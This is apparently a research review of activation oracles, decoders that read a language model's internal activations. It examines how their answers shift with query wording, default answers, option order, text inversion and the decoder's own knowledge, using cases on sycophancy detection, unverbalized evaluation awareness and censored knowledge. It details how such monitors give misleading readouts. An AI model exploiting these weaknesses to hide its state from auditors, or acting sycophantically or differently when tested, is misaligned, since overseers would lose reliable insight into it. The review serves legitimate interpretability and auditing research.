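With a = 11/16 and g = 4/23, r is about 62%. If the decoder guessed evenly between the options, r would be 38%. Both are well above the 12.5% for the open question, where g is close to zero. The correction matters even more for "drive", because a query that yields "drive" 83% of the time on unrelated text would seem to detect that answer well even if the decoder read nothing from the activations. In the positive controls, where the target did recommend driving, the oracle said so in only 3 of 6 runs.

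Jo chose the closed question and used it on activations from just before the recommendation. The oracle output "walk" in 10 of the 16 runs that went on to recommend walking and in 5 of the 6 that went on to recommend driving. That is 68% of the 22 runs, compared with 17% on the unrelated prompts. Jo suggests that the model initially leans towards walking and that long reasoning occasionally overrides this.

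Across five positions before the recommendation, the oracle answered "walk" in 64 of the 102 cases where the injected tokens did not include that word, so it was not just repeating a nearby word. It also answered "walk" in five of the eight cases where the tokens included "drive" or "driving" but not "walk". The surrounding text did have some influence, since the oracle answered "walk" in 12 of the 13 cases where only "walk" appeared within 25 tokens on either side.

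These checks don't rule out that the oracle, itself a fine-tuned copy of Qwen3-8B, may have recovered the car-wash question from the activations and answered it as Qwen3-8B usually does. Unrelated prompts can't test this because they contain no car wash. It would explain why the oracle answered "walk" before most of the "drive" recommendations, and why it did no better on the recommendation itself (11 of 16) than at the two positions before it (12 and 10). The evidence that wording changed the answers is therefore stronger than the evidence that the best wording revealed the target's decision. Jo also tested only one model, one question and one layer, and describes the results from activations as preliminary.

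### A score that barely depends on the prompt

*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) reports almost the same results with seven different Patchscopes prompts. The researchers studied how a model weighs two competing answers. In a typical case, they cite an encyclopedia as saying that the capital of France is New York, then ask the model for the capital. While the model reasons, they measure how strongly its activations represent "Paris" and "New York".

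They inject each activation at the "x" in "Sure, I'll tell you about x", repeating this at several layers of the decoder. "Paris" scores 1 for that activation if any of the resulting texts mentions it, and 0 otherwise. If B(Paris) is the average of these scores over the chosen layers and positions, the final measure is

B(Paris) − B(New York).

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues tested the choice of prompt by rerunning 100 cases with six other prompts, including "This is x", "The answer is x" and a list of repeated words ending in "x". The new difference scores correlated with the originals at 0.94 to 0.99.

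Taking a difference could account for some of this agreement. If one prompt makes the decoder more talkative, and so raises the scores of both candidates by the same amount u, then

(B(Paris) + u) − (B(New York) + u) = B(Paris) − B(New York),

and the effect of the prompt disappears. This is an inference, because the reported correlations are for the difference and not for the separate scores. Averaging probably helps too. Each score pools hundreds of injections per position over many positions, so an odd answer to one of them hardly matters. Jo's counts, by contrast, rest on a single answer per run.

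The choice of statistic also makes agreement easier to reach. A correlation ignores any constant shift between two sets of scores. For example, three cases might score 0.3, 0.1 and −0.1 with one prompt and 0.1, −0.1 and −0.3 with another that favors "New York". The correlation is 1, but the middle case has switched from Paris to New York. Subtraction would not remove this shift, because the shift affects one candidate more than the other. Correlations also tend to be high when cases differ widely, as they did here. For Gemma 3 27B, the median difference ranged from 0.45 for a plain factual question to −0.49 when an instruction told the model to treat the user's claim as authoritative.

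The result is still good evidence that a carefully built score can work when the prompt changes. The score predicted the model's final answer in 90% of cases, compared with about 73% for a count of how often each candidate appeared in the model's text. But the method uses subtraction and requires two known candidates, so an auditor can't use it to find an unknown goal.

### Explanations for the sensitivity

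Jo's explanation is that the oracle had seen questions like "walk or drive?" in training but not open questions about what a model will answer. This is plausible because the training mix has about five yes/no questions for every open-ended one. "What is the model recommending?" did better than "What answer is this model going to give?" and is closer to the open-ended questions about system prompts, although the difference in performance could be chance.

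A result from Karvonen and colleagues also suggests that training affects which kinds of question a decoder answers well. When they varied the learning rate (the size of each training update) for their Claude Haiku 3.5 oracle, its scores on yes/no and open-ended tests sometimes moved in opposite directions.

An untrained decoder is sensitive to how far the prompt is from ordinary text. In the New Zealand example, Patchscopes followed "What is the official currency?" with "and the most common denominations?", as though continuing a list of questions. Karvonen and colleagues likewise suspect that prompt formatting, rather than a basic inability, explains why untrained models scored near chance on their yes/no tests.

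Answer format is a competing explanation, and Jo's three queries can't separate the two because the last one both names the options and changes the rest of the sentence. Adding "What is the model recommending, walk or drive?" would make the comparison fairer. Torrielli and colleagues isolated format more cleanly on the secret-word task by keeping the activations and the query the same. They either let the oracle write freely or scored each of the 20 possible words as its answer. On Qwen3-8B, accuracy rose from 41% with free text to 65% with scoring, far more than the 5% guessing rate could explain. Almost all of the wrong free-text answers named none of the 20 words, and in 40% of those cases scoring picked the right one. The oracle had received enough information to choose the word but didn't produce it in free text.

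The target model's own knowledge can also depend on wording. Li and colleagues introduced PersonaQA, a dataset that gives fictional people attributes such as a favorite food or sport. Karvonen and colleagues built their own version and fine-tuned models on it. When asked directly, without a decoder, these models were above 80% accurate on open questions such as "What is Maria Silva's favorite sport?" but about 55% accurate on yes/no questions such as "Is Maria Silva's favorite sport hockey?". Guessing would give 50% with equal numbers of yes and no answers, so by the correction above, the models could use about 10% of the facts in this format.

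Karvonen and colleagues suggest that this fragility may partly explain why oracles did poorly on PersonaQA, with about 14% accuracy on open questions for the open-weight models. The target's input was only "My name is" and a name, which may not have been enough for its activations to represent the person's favorite food. But fragile knowledge can't by itself explain why two queries give different answers, because both are about the same activations. It can only make the decoder's task harder in general, and perhaps leave a weak signal that the decoder detects with one wording and misses with another.

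The direction of the effect also differs. The PersonaQA models did better on open questions, which resembled their training, while Jo's oracle did better on a closed one. For Llama and Qwen, the oracles beat the targets on the yes/no questions. Familiarity with the type of question fits both patterns, which is the best argument for Jo's explanation. The evidence for format is more direct because Torrielli and colleagues changed nothing else. A direct test of familiarity would train two decoders on the same facts with different question styles and compare their flip shares, but nobody has done this yet.

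### Choosing and combining wordings

Researchers who have correct labels can try several wordings and keep the best, but this selection inflates the result. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* shows by how much. The paper's target model adds a special symbol to its answer when it recognizes a test, which gives the researchers a label for each prompt. They asked an oracle about evaluation or deployment, with the two options in both orders, with and without a fixed opening for the answer, and at three depths. Counting the average of the two orders as a third variant, this made 18 readouts.

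The best of the 18 readouts named deployment first and reached a median AUROC of 0.632 over four benchmarks, higher than the version that averaged both orders. AUROC is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing. The same readout scored 0.362 with the oracle's training switched off, but the best readout for the untrained model scored 0.580. Most of the oracle's apparent advantage therefore came from comparing its best readout with one that suited the untrained model badly.

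An alternative is to ask the question in several ways and use all the answers. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) does this for small models fine-tuned to have a behavioral quirk. It asks an oracle ten generic queries about the difference between the fine-tuned model's activations and a reference model's, using activations from 20 unrelated prompts. A language model that hasn't been told what the quirk is then tries to identify it from the merged descriptions. With this method, no single unlucky wording can ruin the result, and one query may reveal something the others miss.

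However, all ten queries simply ask the oracle to describe the information in the activations, so they may share the same weakness, and ten similar answers would be weaker evidence than they appear. Merging the descriptions also hides whether a claim came from one query or from all of them. Keeping the answers separate would require no extra runs of the oracle and would give a flip share for the case at hand, even when nobody knows the right answer.

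## Default answers and the effect of offering options

A decoder produces an answer even when the activations don't determine one. Karvonen and colleagues did not train their oracles to express uncertainty, and observed that they often answer even with low confidence. In such cases, the answer depends heavily on the query. Each wording has a default answer, and rewording can change that default without changing how much information the decoder extracts from the activations.

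### Separating the default from the signal

A language model computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. For a yes/no query, let m(q, h) be the score for "Yes" minus the score for "No". The decoder favors "Yes" when m is above zero and "No" when it is below. This margin has two parts,

m(q, h) = b(q) + s(q, h),

where b(q) is the default for that wording and s(q, h) is the signal, the part that depends on the activations. The split needs a reference point, since adding 1 to b and subtracting 1 from every s leaves m unchanged. In the invented example below, the reference point is halfway between the positive and negative cases.

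| Correct answer | Signal | Margin if the default is −3 | Margin if the default is −1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | +2 | −1 | +0.5 |
| Yes | +1 | −2 | −0.5 |
| No | −1 | −4 | −2.5 |
| No | −2 | −5 | −3.5 |
| Accuracy | | 50% | 75% |
| AUROC | | 1 | 1 |

With a default of −3, all four margins are negative, so the decoder answers "No" every time and gets half the cases right. The AUROC is still 1 because both positive cases have higher margins than both negative ones. Subtracting the default from each margin recovers the signals in the second column and classifies all four cases correctly. The second wording has a default of −1.5, which raises accuracy by 25 points without giving the decoder any more information about the target.

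AUROC is unaffected by the default because it depends only on comparisons between a positive case h⁺ and a negative case h⁻ under the same query:

m(q, h⁺) − m(q, h⁻) = s(q, h⁺) − s(q, h⁻).

A default that shifts every margin equally leaves the AUROC unchanged, but a change in the signal can alter it. If a third wording gave the positive cases margins of −1 and −4 and the negative cases −2 and −5, one of the four positive-negative pairs would be in the wrong order, so the AUROC would be 0.75 and no single cutoff could classify every case correctly.

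Computing AUROC also requires cases with known answers. AUROC can show that a query is worth asking, but an auditor with a single margin of −2 can't use it to determine whether that margin means "yes" or "no". An auditor with many unlabeled cases could at least rank them by margin and inspect the highest first.

### The "No" default and the sycophancy results

Bauer and colleagues found that oracles built on Qwen models often answer "No" regardless of the question. In one of their tests, the oracle reads activations from the target's reasoning and has to detect whether the response is sycophantic, meaning that it tells users what they want to hear. The original activation oracle had an accuracy of 0.50 and an AUROC of 0.83. Its margins therefore contained a good deal of information that was missing from its answers.

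They also report that changing "Is this sycophantic?" to "Is this response somewhat sycophantic?" can easily change accuracy by 20 percentage points, while AUROC stays fairly stable. "Somewhat" sets a lower bar, so a careful human judge would also say "yes" more often. But the stable AUROC implies that the new wording mostly changed the decoder's default answer, not how it ranked the cases.

It isn't clear where the "No" comes from. The yes/no questions in the original training mix had roughly equal numbers of each answer, so a simple imbalance there can't explain it. The underlying language model may be responsible. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some ordinary models are strongly biased towards "yes" and others towards "no". It also computes accuracy separately for questions whose answer is "yes" and those whose answer is "no",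 and reports the lower figure. This would expose such a bias in an oracle, since one that always answered "No" would score zero.

An earlier test made oracles look much worse at detecting sycophancy. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) took questions from Scruples, a dataset of everyday ethical dilemmas, on which a hint about the user's preference reliably flipped Qwen3-32B's answer. They compared ten prompts containing the hint with ten that lacked it, and asked the oracle questions such as "Is this answer influenced by the user?". The oracle's AUROC was 0.60 with activations from the target's whole turn, and there was little signal at most other positions. A linear probe reached 0.77, but that figure is probably too high because they tested the probe on its training examples.

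Bauer and colleagues also used Scruples, with questions such as "Is this response sycophantic?", and worked mostly with the smaller Qwen3-8B. In their paper, they call the earlier near-chance results "largely a calibration artifact", meaning that the oracle had a signal but its default answer was miscalibrated. In their blog post, they more cautiously describe the default as part of the problem.

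This explanation fits their own pair of numbers well. Whether it fits the 0.60 depends on how Jakkli and colleagues computed it, which they don't specify. If they ranked the cases by margin, the default had already canceled and can't be to blame. But it is also possible to compute an AUROC from the answers alone, counting "Yes" as 1 and "No" as 0. Many pairs then tie, each tie counts as half, and the result is

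AUROC = (1 + H − F)/2,

where H is the share of sycophantic cases that get a "Yes" and F is the share of other cases that do. An oracle that almost always says "No" has H and F near zero, so it scores close to 0.5 however good its margins are. In that case the explanation could cover both results.

The difference may also be partly chance. If each of the 20 prompts supplied one case, a standard approximation puts the 95% interval for an AUROC of 0.60 at roughly 0.35 to 0.85. That range includes both 0.50, the score expected from guessing, and the 0.83 that Bauer and colleagues found. The earlier result was therefore weak evidence that oracles can't detect sycophancy.

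A "No" default doesn't explain the other failures in the same work. Jakkli and colleagues gave the target logic and math problems, some complete and some lacking a key fact, and asked the oracle whether the target was missing information. The oracle reported missing information for 78% of the text segments from incomplete problems, but also for 59% of those from complete ones, so its default here leaned towards "yes". The oracle also had to name what was missing, and adjusting a yes/no cutoff can't make that description correct.

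Using margins doesn't guarantee a good result either. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* scored every readout by the difference in logits between "evaluation" and "deployment", and its best readout did only modestly better than guessing. Some individual AUROCs were far below 0.5, which means that those readouts tended to rank the prompts in the wrong order. On BBH, a set of reasoning problems, the first word of the prompt is either "Answer" or "Make" and almost determines whether the target will treat the prompt as a test. The readout from that word's activations had an AUROC of 0.967 when the target had no system prompt, but only 0.103 when a one-sentence system prompt stated which model family the target belonged to. The oracle distinguished the two kinds of prompt in both conditions but ranked them in opposite orders.

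Reversed rankings also complicate the comparison with the untrained model. At the end of the prompt, the trained oracle scored 0.716 on BBH and 0.702 on EvalAwareBench, a benchmark built around cues that reveal a test. With the oracle's training switched off, the same readout scored 0.196 and 0.294. Reversing the untrained model's rankings would raise those scores to 0.804 and 0.706, at least as good as the oracle's. On these two benchmarks, training seems to have corrected the direction of the signal without making it stronger. An auditor would need labels to discover that the untrained model's rankings were backwards and reverse them.

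### Measuring the default for a single case

An auditor with only one case has to estimate b(q) and subtract it. An obvious way is to ask the question with nothing injected and record the margin. This goes wrong if injection itself pushes the decoder towards one answer, whatever the activation contains. The margin then has a third part,

m(q, h) = b(q) + g(h) + s(q, h),

where g(h) is the general push and is the same for every yes/no question.

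Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, measured such a push in a related setting, where a model reports on changes to its own activations. They added a concept vector to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's activations over one sentence, then asked the model whether it had detected an injected thought there. Without an injection, the average margin of "Yes" over "No" was −3.96, a strong "No". The strongest injection at the first layer raised the margin by 3.19, which left it negative. After they subtracted the no-injection default, the model appeared to detect 97.3% of the injections.

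They then injected the same vectors and asked questions whose answer is plainly "no", such as "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?". The margins on these questions rose by 3.22. Subtracting this rise from the earlier one leaves −0.03, so the injection had made "Yes" more likely in general, and the model showed no sign of detecting the injection. The average difference across all 40 combinations of layer and strength was −0.01. In the middle and later layers, the injection pushed slightly towards "No" instead.

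Other studies have found that injection causes little or no general shift toward answering "yes". *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) reports a similar control on Claude Opus 4.1, with no increase in "yes" answers to unrelated questions. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found that injection changed the probability of "yes" by less than 0.2% on questions with an obvious answer. Hahami and colleagues suggest that larger models may behave differently from the small one they tested.

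The unit of measurement may also explain some of the disagreement. If a question starts with a margin of −10, raising it by 3 increases the probability of "yes" from about 0.005% to 0.09%, which looks like no effect. Researchers who count answers or measure probabilities can therefore easily miss a push toward "yes" on questions with obvious answers. Ambiguous questions show it more clearly. In *Latent Introspection*, these shifted by at most 8.0%, compared with 39.1% for the largest shift on a question about the injection. A move from 50% to 58% is a margin shift of only about 0.3, so the general push in that study was probably small. However, some deliberately confusing questions shifted more than the questions about injection did.

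These experiments used models that were not trained to read injected activations, and trained oracles may show a smaller push or none. The precaution still takes little effort. Jo's unrelated prompts, which revealed the "drive" default, had activations injected as usual, so they measured b and any typical push together. A control question serves the same purpose by keeping the activations and changing the question, provided the researcher also measures the control question's own default.

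### The same numbers for every problem

The oracle also gives default answers to open questions. Jakkli and colleagues had Qwen3-32B answer arithmetic problems immediately, without written reasoning, and asked the oracle to predict each answer from activations saved before Qwen3-32B had written any of it. The true answers in the four printed examples are −8369, 909, 2408 and 138. When asked what number the model was about to produce, the oracle answered "the number 10" all four times. When asked what the model was planning to answer, it gave "value of 12" for two of the problems and "value of 123456789" for a third. The workshop version of the work reports that the same few numbers recurred regardless of the problem.

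The decoder's answer mostly stayed the same when the problem changed, but rewording the question changed it from "10" to "12". An auditor who saw only one of these replies would have no reason to doubt it, because "10" is a reasonable answer to an arithmetic problem. Asking the same question about several unrelated problems reveals the default.

The task may be partly unfair, because a model writes a long number one token at a time and its activations may not contain all of −8369 before it starts writing. This doesn't explain why the oracle failed in the same way on 1 + 1.

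A constant answer also doesn't prove that the signal is absent. For an open question, each possible answer has its own default, and the decoder usually writes the answer with the highest total. Suppose an oracle typically gives "10" a probability of 30% and "138" a probability of 0.1%. For a problem whose answer is 138, it gives them 28% and 2%. It still writes "10", but "138" is now 20 times as likely as usual. Dividing each probability by its typical value would reveal this, just as subtracting b does for a yes/no question. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* cites work showing that this kind of correction greatly improved the accuracy of ordinary language models. Jakkli and colleagues acknowledge that the right number may have been high on the oracle's list of candidates, but they didn't check.

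### Multiple-choice questions

Listing the possible answers in the query rules out "10" and replies too vague to be wrong. Jakkli and colleagues tried this at 15 points where the target backtracks, using a language model to write a four-option question for each. In one case, the target had obtained both 168 and 840 and written a question about which was correct. The options included being confident in one answer while verifying the other, being uncertain between the two, and abandoning both. The oracle correctly chose uncertainty.

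The oracle answered 66% of the four-option questions correctly, or about 10 of 15. Random guessing would do that well less than once in a thousand attempts. By comparison, about 10% of the oracle's free-text explanations of backtracking were both correct and specific, although those came from a different and much larger set of cases.

Even guessing is the wrong baseline here, however. A language model that received only the text at the point of backtracking, such as a period followed by "Wait", scored 47%, or 7 of 15. It had almost nothing to go on except the questions themselves, so their wording must have made some correct options easy to pick. This is a default that the question writer introduces. Taking 7 in 15 as the chance of a correct guess, the correction for guessing used earlier for Jo's results gives

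r = (10/15 − 7/15)/(1 − 7/15) = 3/8,

so the oracle would have read the answer from the activations in about 38% of cases. With the nominal guessing rate of one in four, the estimate would be 56%.

The oracle also beat the text-only model by only three questions. Even if it correctly answered every question the text-only model did, plus three more, a sign test would give a p-value of 0.25. The results are therefore decent evidence that the oracle can choose a plausible description, but weak evidence that it needed the activations to do so.

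Options help most when a researcher already knows what the answer could be. In the secret-word task, Torrielli and colleagues found that scoring a full list of candidates separated right answers from wrong ones better than any other method they compared. In an audit, the list may not include the true answer. The oracle will then usually pick a wrong option, which looks the same as a correct choice. Adding an option such as "none of these" would help only if the oracle chose it when the true answer was missing, and the oracle also has a default rate of choosing that option.

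### The order of the options

Language models often favor an option because of its place in the list. Suppose that a decoder has to choose between "evaluation" and "deployment", that m is now the score for "evaluation" minus the score for "deployment", and that the decoder adds p to whichever option comes last. The two orders give

m₁ = b + s + p with "evaluation" last, and m₂ = b + s − p with "evaluation" first.

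Averaging the two margins gives b + s, which removes the position effect. If b + s is 0.4 and p is 1, the margins are 1.4 and −0.6. The decoder answers "evaluation" in one order and "deployment" in the other, and the average of 0.4 gives the answer it would have given without the position effect. When the two orders produce different answers, the position effect is larger than the rest of the margin, so the answer deserves little confidence.

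Averaging removes p and leaves b. If a decoder is biased toward the word "deployment" wherever it appears, that bias remains after averaging, so the default has to be measured separately. For yes/no questions, the nearest equivalent is to also ask the opposite question, for instance whether a response is sycophantic and whether it is free of sycophancy. A general bias toward "No" lowers both margins equally, so subtracting one from the other cancels it. This works only if the decoder handles the negated question just as well as the original.

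If position only added a constant to the scores, each order and their average would have the same AUROC, because a constant, like the default, doesn't change how the cases rank. In the evaluation-awareness study, however, naming "deployment" first gave a higher AUROC than averaging the orders, so the order of the options must have changed the ranking of the cases as well as the overall lean. Averaging avoids relying entirely on a bad order, but it can also perform worse than a good one, and only labeled cases can show which order is good.

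Four options can be listed in 24 orders, but four rotations are enough to put each option in each position once. Hahami and colleagues applied the same principle to the injection. They showed the model ten sentences, injected a vector into one and asked which it was, repeating this until every sentence had received the injection. A general push towards "Yes" can't help with this question, and a preference for, say, the first sentence helps only one time in ten. The model that had failed the yes/no version was right up to 88% of the time when the vector was injected in an early layer. In a second test, it had to say which of two sentences had the stronger injection, and the researchers then swapped the strengths and asked again. It was right 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In both tests, accuracy fell to chance for injections in later layers.

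## Answers taken from the decoder's own knowledge or from recovered text

Even after correcting for default answers, a decoder can be right for reasons that have little to do with the target model. Suppose the target reads a sentence about Japan and the decoder, asked for the currency, names the yen. The target's activations may have represented the yen, or the decoder may have recovered only the word "Japan" and supplied the currency itself. A test would mark the answer correct in either case.

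### Recall and text inversion

A decoder that began as an ordinary language model keeps most of what that model learned, and it can answer from this knowledge without using the activations. In text inversion, the decoder uses the activations only to recover the text that the target was reading, then answers as any reader of that text would. Bauer and colleagues point out that an oracle could match a perfect one on some tests this way. In the yen example, the decoder uses both shortcuts, getting the country through text inversion and recalling the currency.

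Sometimes the decoder's answer repeats part of the recovered text. In one example from Li and colleagues, the target model's input was "Balearic islands. Paella is a characteristic". When they asked a decoder trained on the LatentQA data for the country of origin, it named the Balearic Islands instead of Spain.

Most of the training examples for activation oracles involve recovering the tokens near an activation. Jakkli and colleagues observe that this kind of text inversion can mislead users of any method that reads activations, but they consider oracles more likely to fail this way because their training directly rewards it.

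Some notation helps to show what a decoder could add to the text. Let x be everything the target has read up to some token, and let w be the target's weights. The activation at that token is a function of the two,

h = F(x, w).

An auditor who has the text x lacks only the target's weights w, so anything new in the activation must come from those weights. It could be a fact that the target learned in training, or a conclusion that the target draws from x and the auditor would miss. Li and colleagues call information privileged if a model's internals reveal it and ordinary prompting does not.

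A decoder that began as a copy of the target has nearly the same weights, so once it has recovered the text x, it can often reconstruct the target's conclusion instead of reading it from the activations. On questions of general knowledge, both routes lead to the same answer. Telling them apart requires a target that has knowledge the decoder lacks.

### Queries that name the topic

A query can cue a decoder to recall facts from its own training. Jakkli and colleagues had found in earlier work that Qwen3 models have learned facts about politically sensitive topics in China but give false answers about them or refuse to discuss them. An auditor might use an oracle to find out what such a model is withholding. But if the auditor asks whether the model is hiding information about organ harvesting, a "yes" proves very little. The oracle is itself a fine-tuned Qwen3 that learned the same facts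 from the same training data, and mentioning organ harvesting cues it to recall the relevant ones.

To test this, Jakkli and colleagues asked the oracle the same questions with no activations injected. They used three target prompts, about the persecution of Falun Gong, the events at Tiananmen Square in 1989 and the detention camps for Uyghurs. The oracle's answers were comparable or better without the activations. An ordinary copy of Qwen that received the conversation as text did about as well as the oracle on most prompts. The later version of the work, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, concludes that the oracle's answers on these topics come mainly from its own knowledge.

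Jakkli and colleagues suspect that training the oracle partly undid the original model's censorship. If so, an oracle could produce facts that the target refuses to state, and an auditor could easily but mistakenly think they had discovered hidden knowledge.

The experiment used only three prompts, so it is more a demonstration than a measurement. It shows that the oracle could answer correctly without the activations, but not whether it used them when they were present. Even so, a correct answer on these topics is no evidence about the target.

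A vaguer query, such as "Is the model hiding anything?", would only partly help. It doesn't name a topic for the oracle to recall facts about, but the target's prompt still mentions Tiananmen Square. The oracle could recover that name by text inversion and then answer from its own knowledge as before.

### A reader that has only the text

The factual tests that researchers originally used to evaluate these decoders have the same weakness. Li and colleagues showed this by testing Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which served as both target and decoder, without the activations. They gave it the target's input followed by the query and let it answer normally.

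They then tested whether the activations contain enough of the text for a decoder to do the same. They trained another copy of Llama on 8.8 million web passages to reconstruct the target's input from all its activations at layer 15. On the factual tests, which were not part of this training, the reconstructions were nearly perfect, scoring 95 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of how many word sequences two texts share. An ordinary Llama then answered the queries from the reconstructed text alone.

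| Fact requested | Patchscopes | Trained decoder | Original text only | Reconstructed text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Country a food comes from | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Position an athlete plays | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Sport an athlete plays | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Company behind a product | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
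| Constellation of a star | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Average | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The scores for the two decoders are averages over layers 1 to 15. Patchscopes falls well short of the model that only read the text, even though it is counted as correct if any injection layer produces the right answer. The trained decoder ties with the text-only model, but on Ministral, another model with 8 billion parameters, it does worse, averaging 0.61 against 0.68.

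The tie depends on giving each kind of question equal weight, so that the 36 questions about foods count as much as the 1,344 about athletes' positions. If every question counts equally, the trained decoder leads by about 71% to 66%, because it did significantly better on both kinds of question about athletes. This lead might come from privileged information, or it might come from the scoring. Li and colleagues scored only the first 20 tokens of each answer, and an ordinary chat model often hasn't given its answer by then, while the trained decoder had learned to answer briefly.

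Patchscopes injects a single activation, which holds much less of the text. The best reconstructions from one activation scored only 13 on BLEU and often had the right structure but the wrong details. For example, "After moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" became "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005". An ordinary Llama still answered about 30% of the questions correctly from these reconstructions, while Patchscopes answered about 10% correctly when it was likewise limited to layer 15 and one injection layer.

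These results show that the decoders could answer by text inversion, but not that they do. A high score on these tests would look the same in either case. The tests can still show that information about the input has survived in the activations.

Text inversion may be the better method when the question is about the text itself. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) train a model to reconstruct a passage of up to 64 tokens from the activation at its last token. A separate model, which sees neither the activation nor the original passage, then answers questions from the reconstruction. With activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, their best version scored 0.62 on questions about the passage's gist and details, compared with 0.42 for an activation oracle and 0.48 for a decoder trained on the LatentQA data.

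Some of this lead may come from optimizing for the grader, because the model that graded the answers also supplied the rewards during training. The reconstructions got worse in other ways as the scores rose. After four rounds of this training, 37% consisted largely of repeated phrases, up from 1.5%.

The design does limit the influence of wording. The first model doesn't receive the auditor's question, so rewording it can change only the second step, which the auditor can check against the reconstruction. But training a model to reproduce the source text doesn't teach it to report anything else, so it would be unsuitable for finding a secret that the text doesn't contain.

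### Invented people

Li and colleagues built PersonaQA, a dataset of fictional people, so that the target would have learned facts that the decoder had not. They fine-tuned targets on biographies and interviews of 72 people, each with a country and five favorites, such as a food and a sport. They then collected activations while the target read "My name is" followed by a person's name, and asked the decoders about that person. Neither decoder was trained on the biographies.

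The dataset has three versions. In the first, the attributes fit stereotypes about the names, so Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket. In the second, Li and colleagues shuffled the attributes among the people, so Aziz comes from France and likes skiing. The third uses invented words throughout, with people such as Gravos Brixuna, who comes from Veloria and plays Zephyrball.

The trained decoder named the right country 72% of the time on the stereotyped version but 3% of the time on the shuffled version. The first score alone would look like a successful readout of facts the target had learned. On the invented version, both decoders scored 0.00 for all six attributes, even though the target had learned those facts. When prompted directly, it completed them correctly from 50% of the time for board games to 92% for music.

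Relabeling the answers shows where the 72% probably came from. Li and colleagues took the decoder's answers about the target that had learned the shuffled facts and scored them against the stereotyped facts, which that target had never been taught:

| Attribute | Match with the facts the target learned | Match with the stereotyped facts |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.03 | 0.94 |
| Food | 0.03 | 0.17 |
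| Drink | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Music | 0.06 | 0.49 |
| Sport | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| Board game | 0.01 | 0.42 |

The decoder evidently recovered the name from the activations and guessed the rest. It matched the stereotyped countries more often when the target had learned different ones (0.94) than when the target had learned the stereotyped ones (0.72). It is unclear why, but the difference does not suggest that the target's knowledge helped.

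Patchscopes scored higher on the shuffled version, with 24% for sports and 27% for board games, but it had 32 chances at each question, one for each injection layer. When Li and colleagues asked an ordinary Llama the same questions 32 times without any activations, it got 19% for both.

They also tested the reverse case, with a target that knew nothing about the invented people and a decoder that had learned about them. A decoder that reported only what the target knew should have scored zero, but the trained decoder scored between 0.12, for countries, and 0.45, for foods. Each attribute had at most ten possible answers, so random guessing would be right at least 10% of the time, and the result for countries is barely better than that. The result for foods is harder to explain by guessing. In either case, the information can't have come from the target, so an auditor reading the decoder's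 confident answers could have mistaken the decoder's knowledge for the target's.

The zeros on the invented people are harder to interpret. A decoder that never saw the word "Zephyrball" in training may fail to produce it even if the activations indicate it. Li and colleagues made a larger set of 200 invented people and trained a decoder on 160 of them to familiarize it with the vocabulary. On the other 40, which only the target model had been trained on, the decoder averaged 24% and a linear probe averaged 25%. Uniform guessing would give 10%, so unfamiliar vocabulary could explain part of the original failure.

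The probe's low score also suggests that the activations contained little information about a person's favorite sport, perhaps because the target doesn't retrieve it from the name alone. The zeros therefore show that these decoders don't report everything a target has learned, but they are weaker evidence that the decoders miss information present in the activations. The relabeling test doesn't have this problem, because the decoder gave a definite answer that came from somewhere other than the facts the target had learned.

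### The same words in different contexts

Fine-tuned facts are one way to separate the target's state from the text. Another is to keep the words the same and change what came before them. Jakkli and colleagues did this by writing the logic and math problems in 25 pairs, each with a complete version and one missing a key fact. In one pair, the complete version gives a swimming pool's length and width, and the incomplete version gives only its floor area. They then found 54 short stretches of the target's reasoning, such as "That means we only need to", that don't reveal which version it was solving.

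The oracle had reported missing information more often for the incomplete problems (78%) than for the complete ones (59%), but that difference could come from the words, since the target writes differently when a problem is incomplete. So the researchers ran the target on the incomplete problem but, at the point of measurement, replaced its words with those from the complete one. The oracle then reported missing information for 57% of the segments. In 53 of 54 cases, its classification matched the one it gave for the complete problem.

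Changing the underlying problem therefore made almost no difference, while changing the words and keeping the incomplete problem lowered the figure from 78% to 57%. This is what one would expect if the oracle judges the text itself.

The argument has two gaps. Jakkli and colleagues compared yes/no answers, and if the decoder defaults to one answer, the activations could change the margin between "Yes" and "No" by too little to flip the answer. They also report no linear probe for this test, so it isn't clear whether the activations at those neutral words contained the difference. When the target wrote "That means we only need to", it may not have represented the missing dimension in a form that any tool could read.

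The second experiment started from cases where the oracle had correctly explained why the target was about to backtrack. It changed the preceding reasoning so that the target would backtrack for a different reason, but kept the tokens that supplied the activations the same. In one case, the target was checking that 17 × 23 = 391. The original text used the identity (a − b)(a + b) = a² − b², and the oracle's explanation was that the target was exploring algebraic identities. The edited text checked only the last digit, and the oracle's explanation became that the target was unsure about the result beyond that digit.

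The oracle updated its explanation correctly in 8 of 15 such cases. In all eight, the new explanation repeated a keyword from just before the measured tokens. Of the other seven, it kept its earlier explanation in five and changed to a wrong one in two.

In the multiplication example, the activations came from a period and "Wait," in both versions. The oracle must have obtained the idea of checking digits from those activations, because nothing else it received contained that idea. It was therefore reading context that attention had carried forward, not just recognizing the tokens themselves. But anyone with the transcript could read the same context. And because the researchers changed the reason for backtracking by changing the text, even a perfect oracle would often have used a nearby word. The experiment found no evidence of deeper reading, but it doesn't rule it out.

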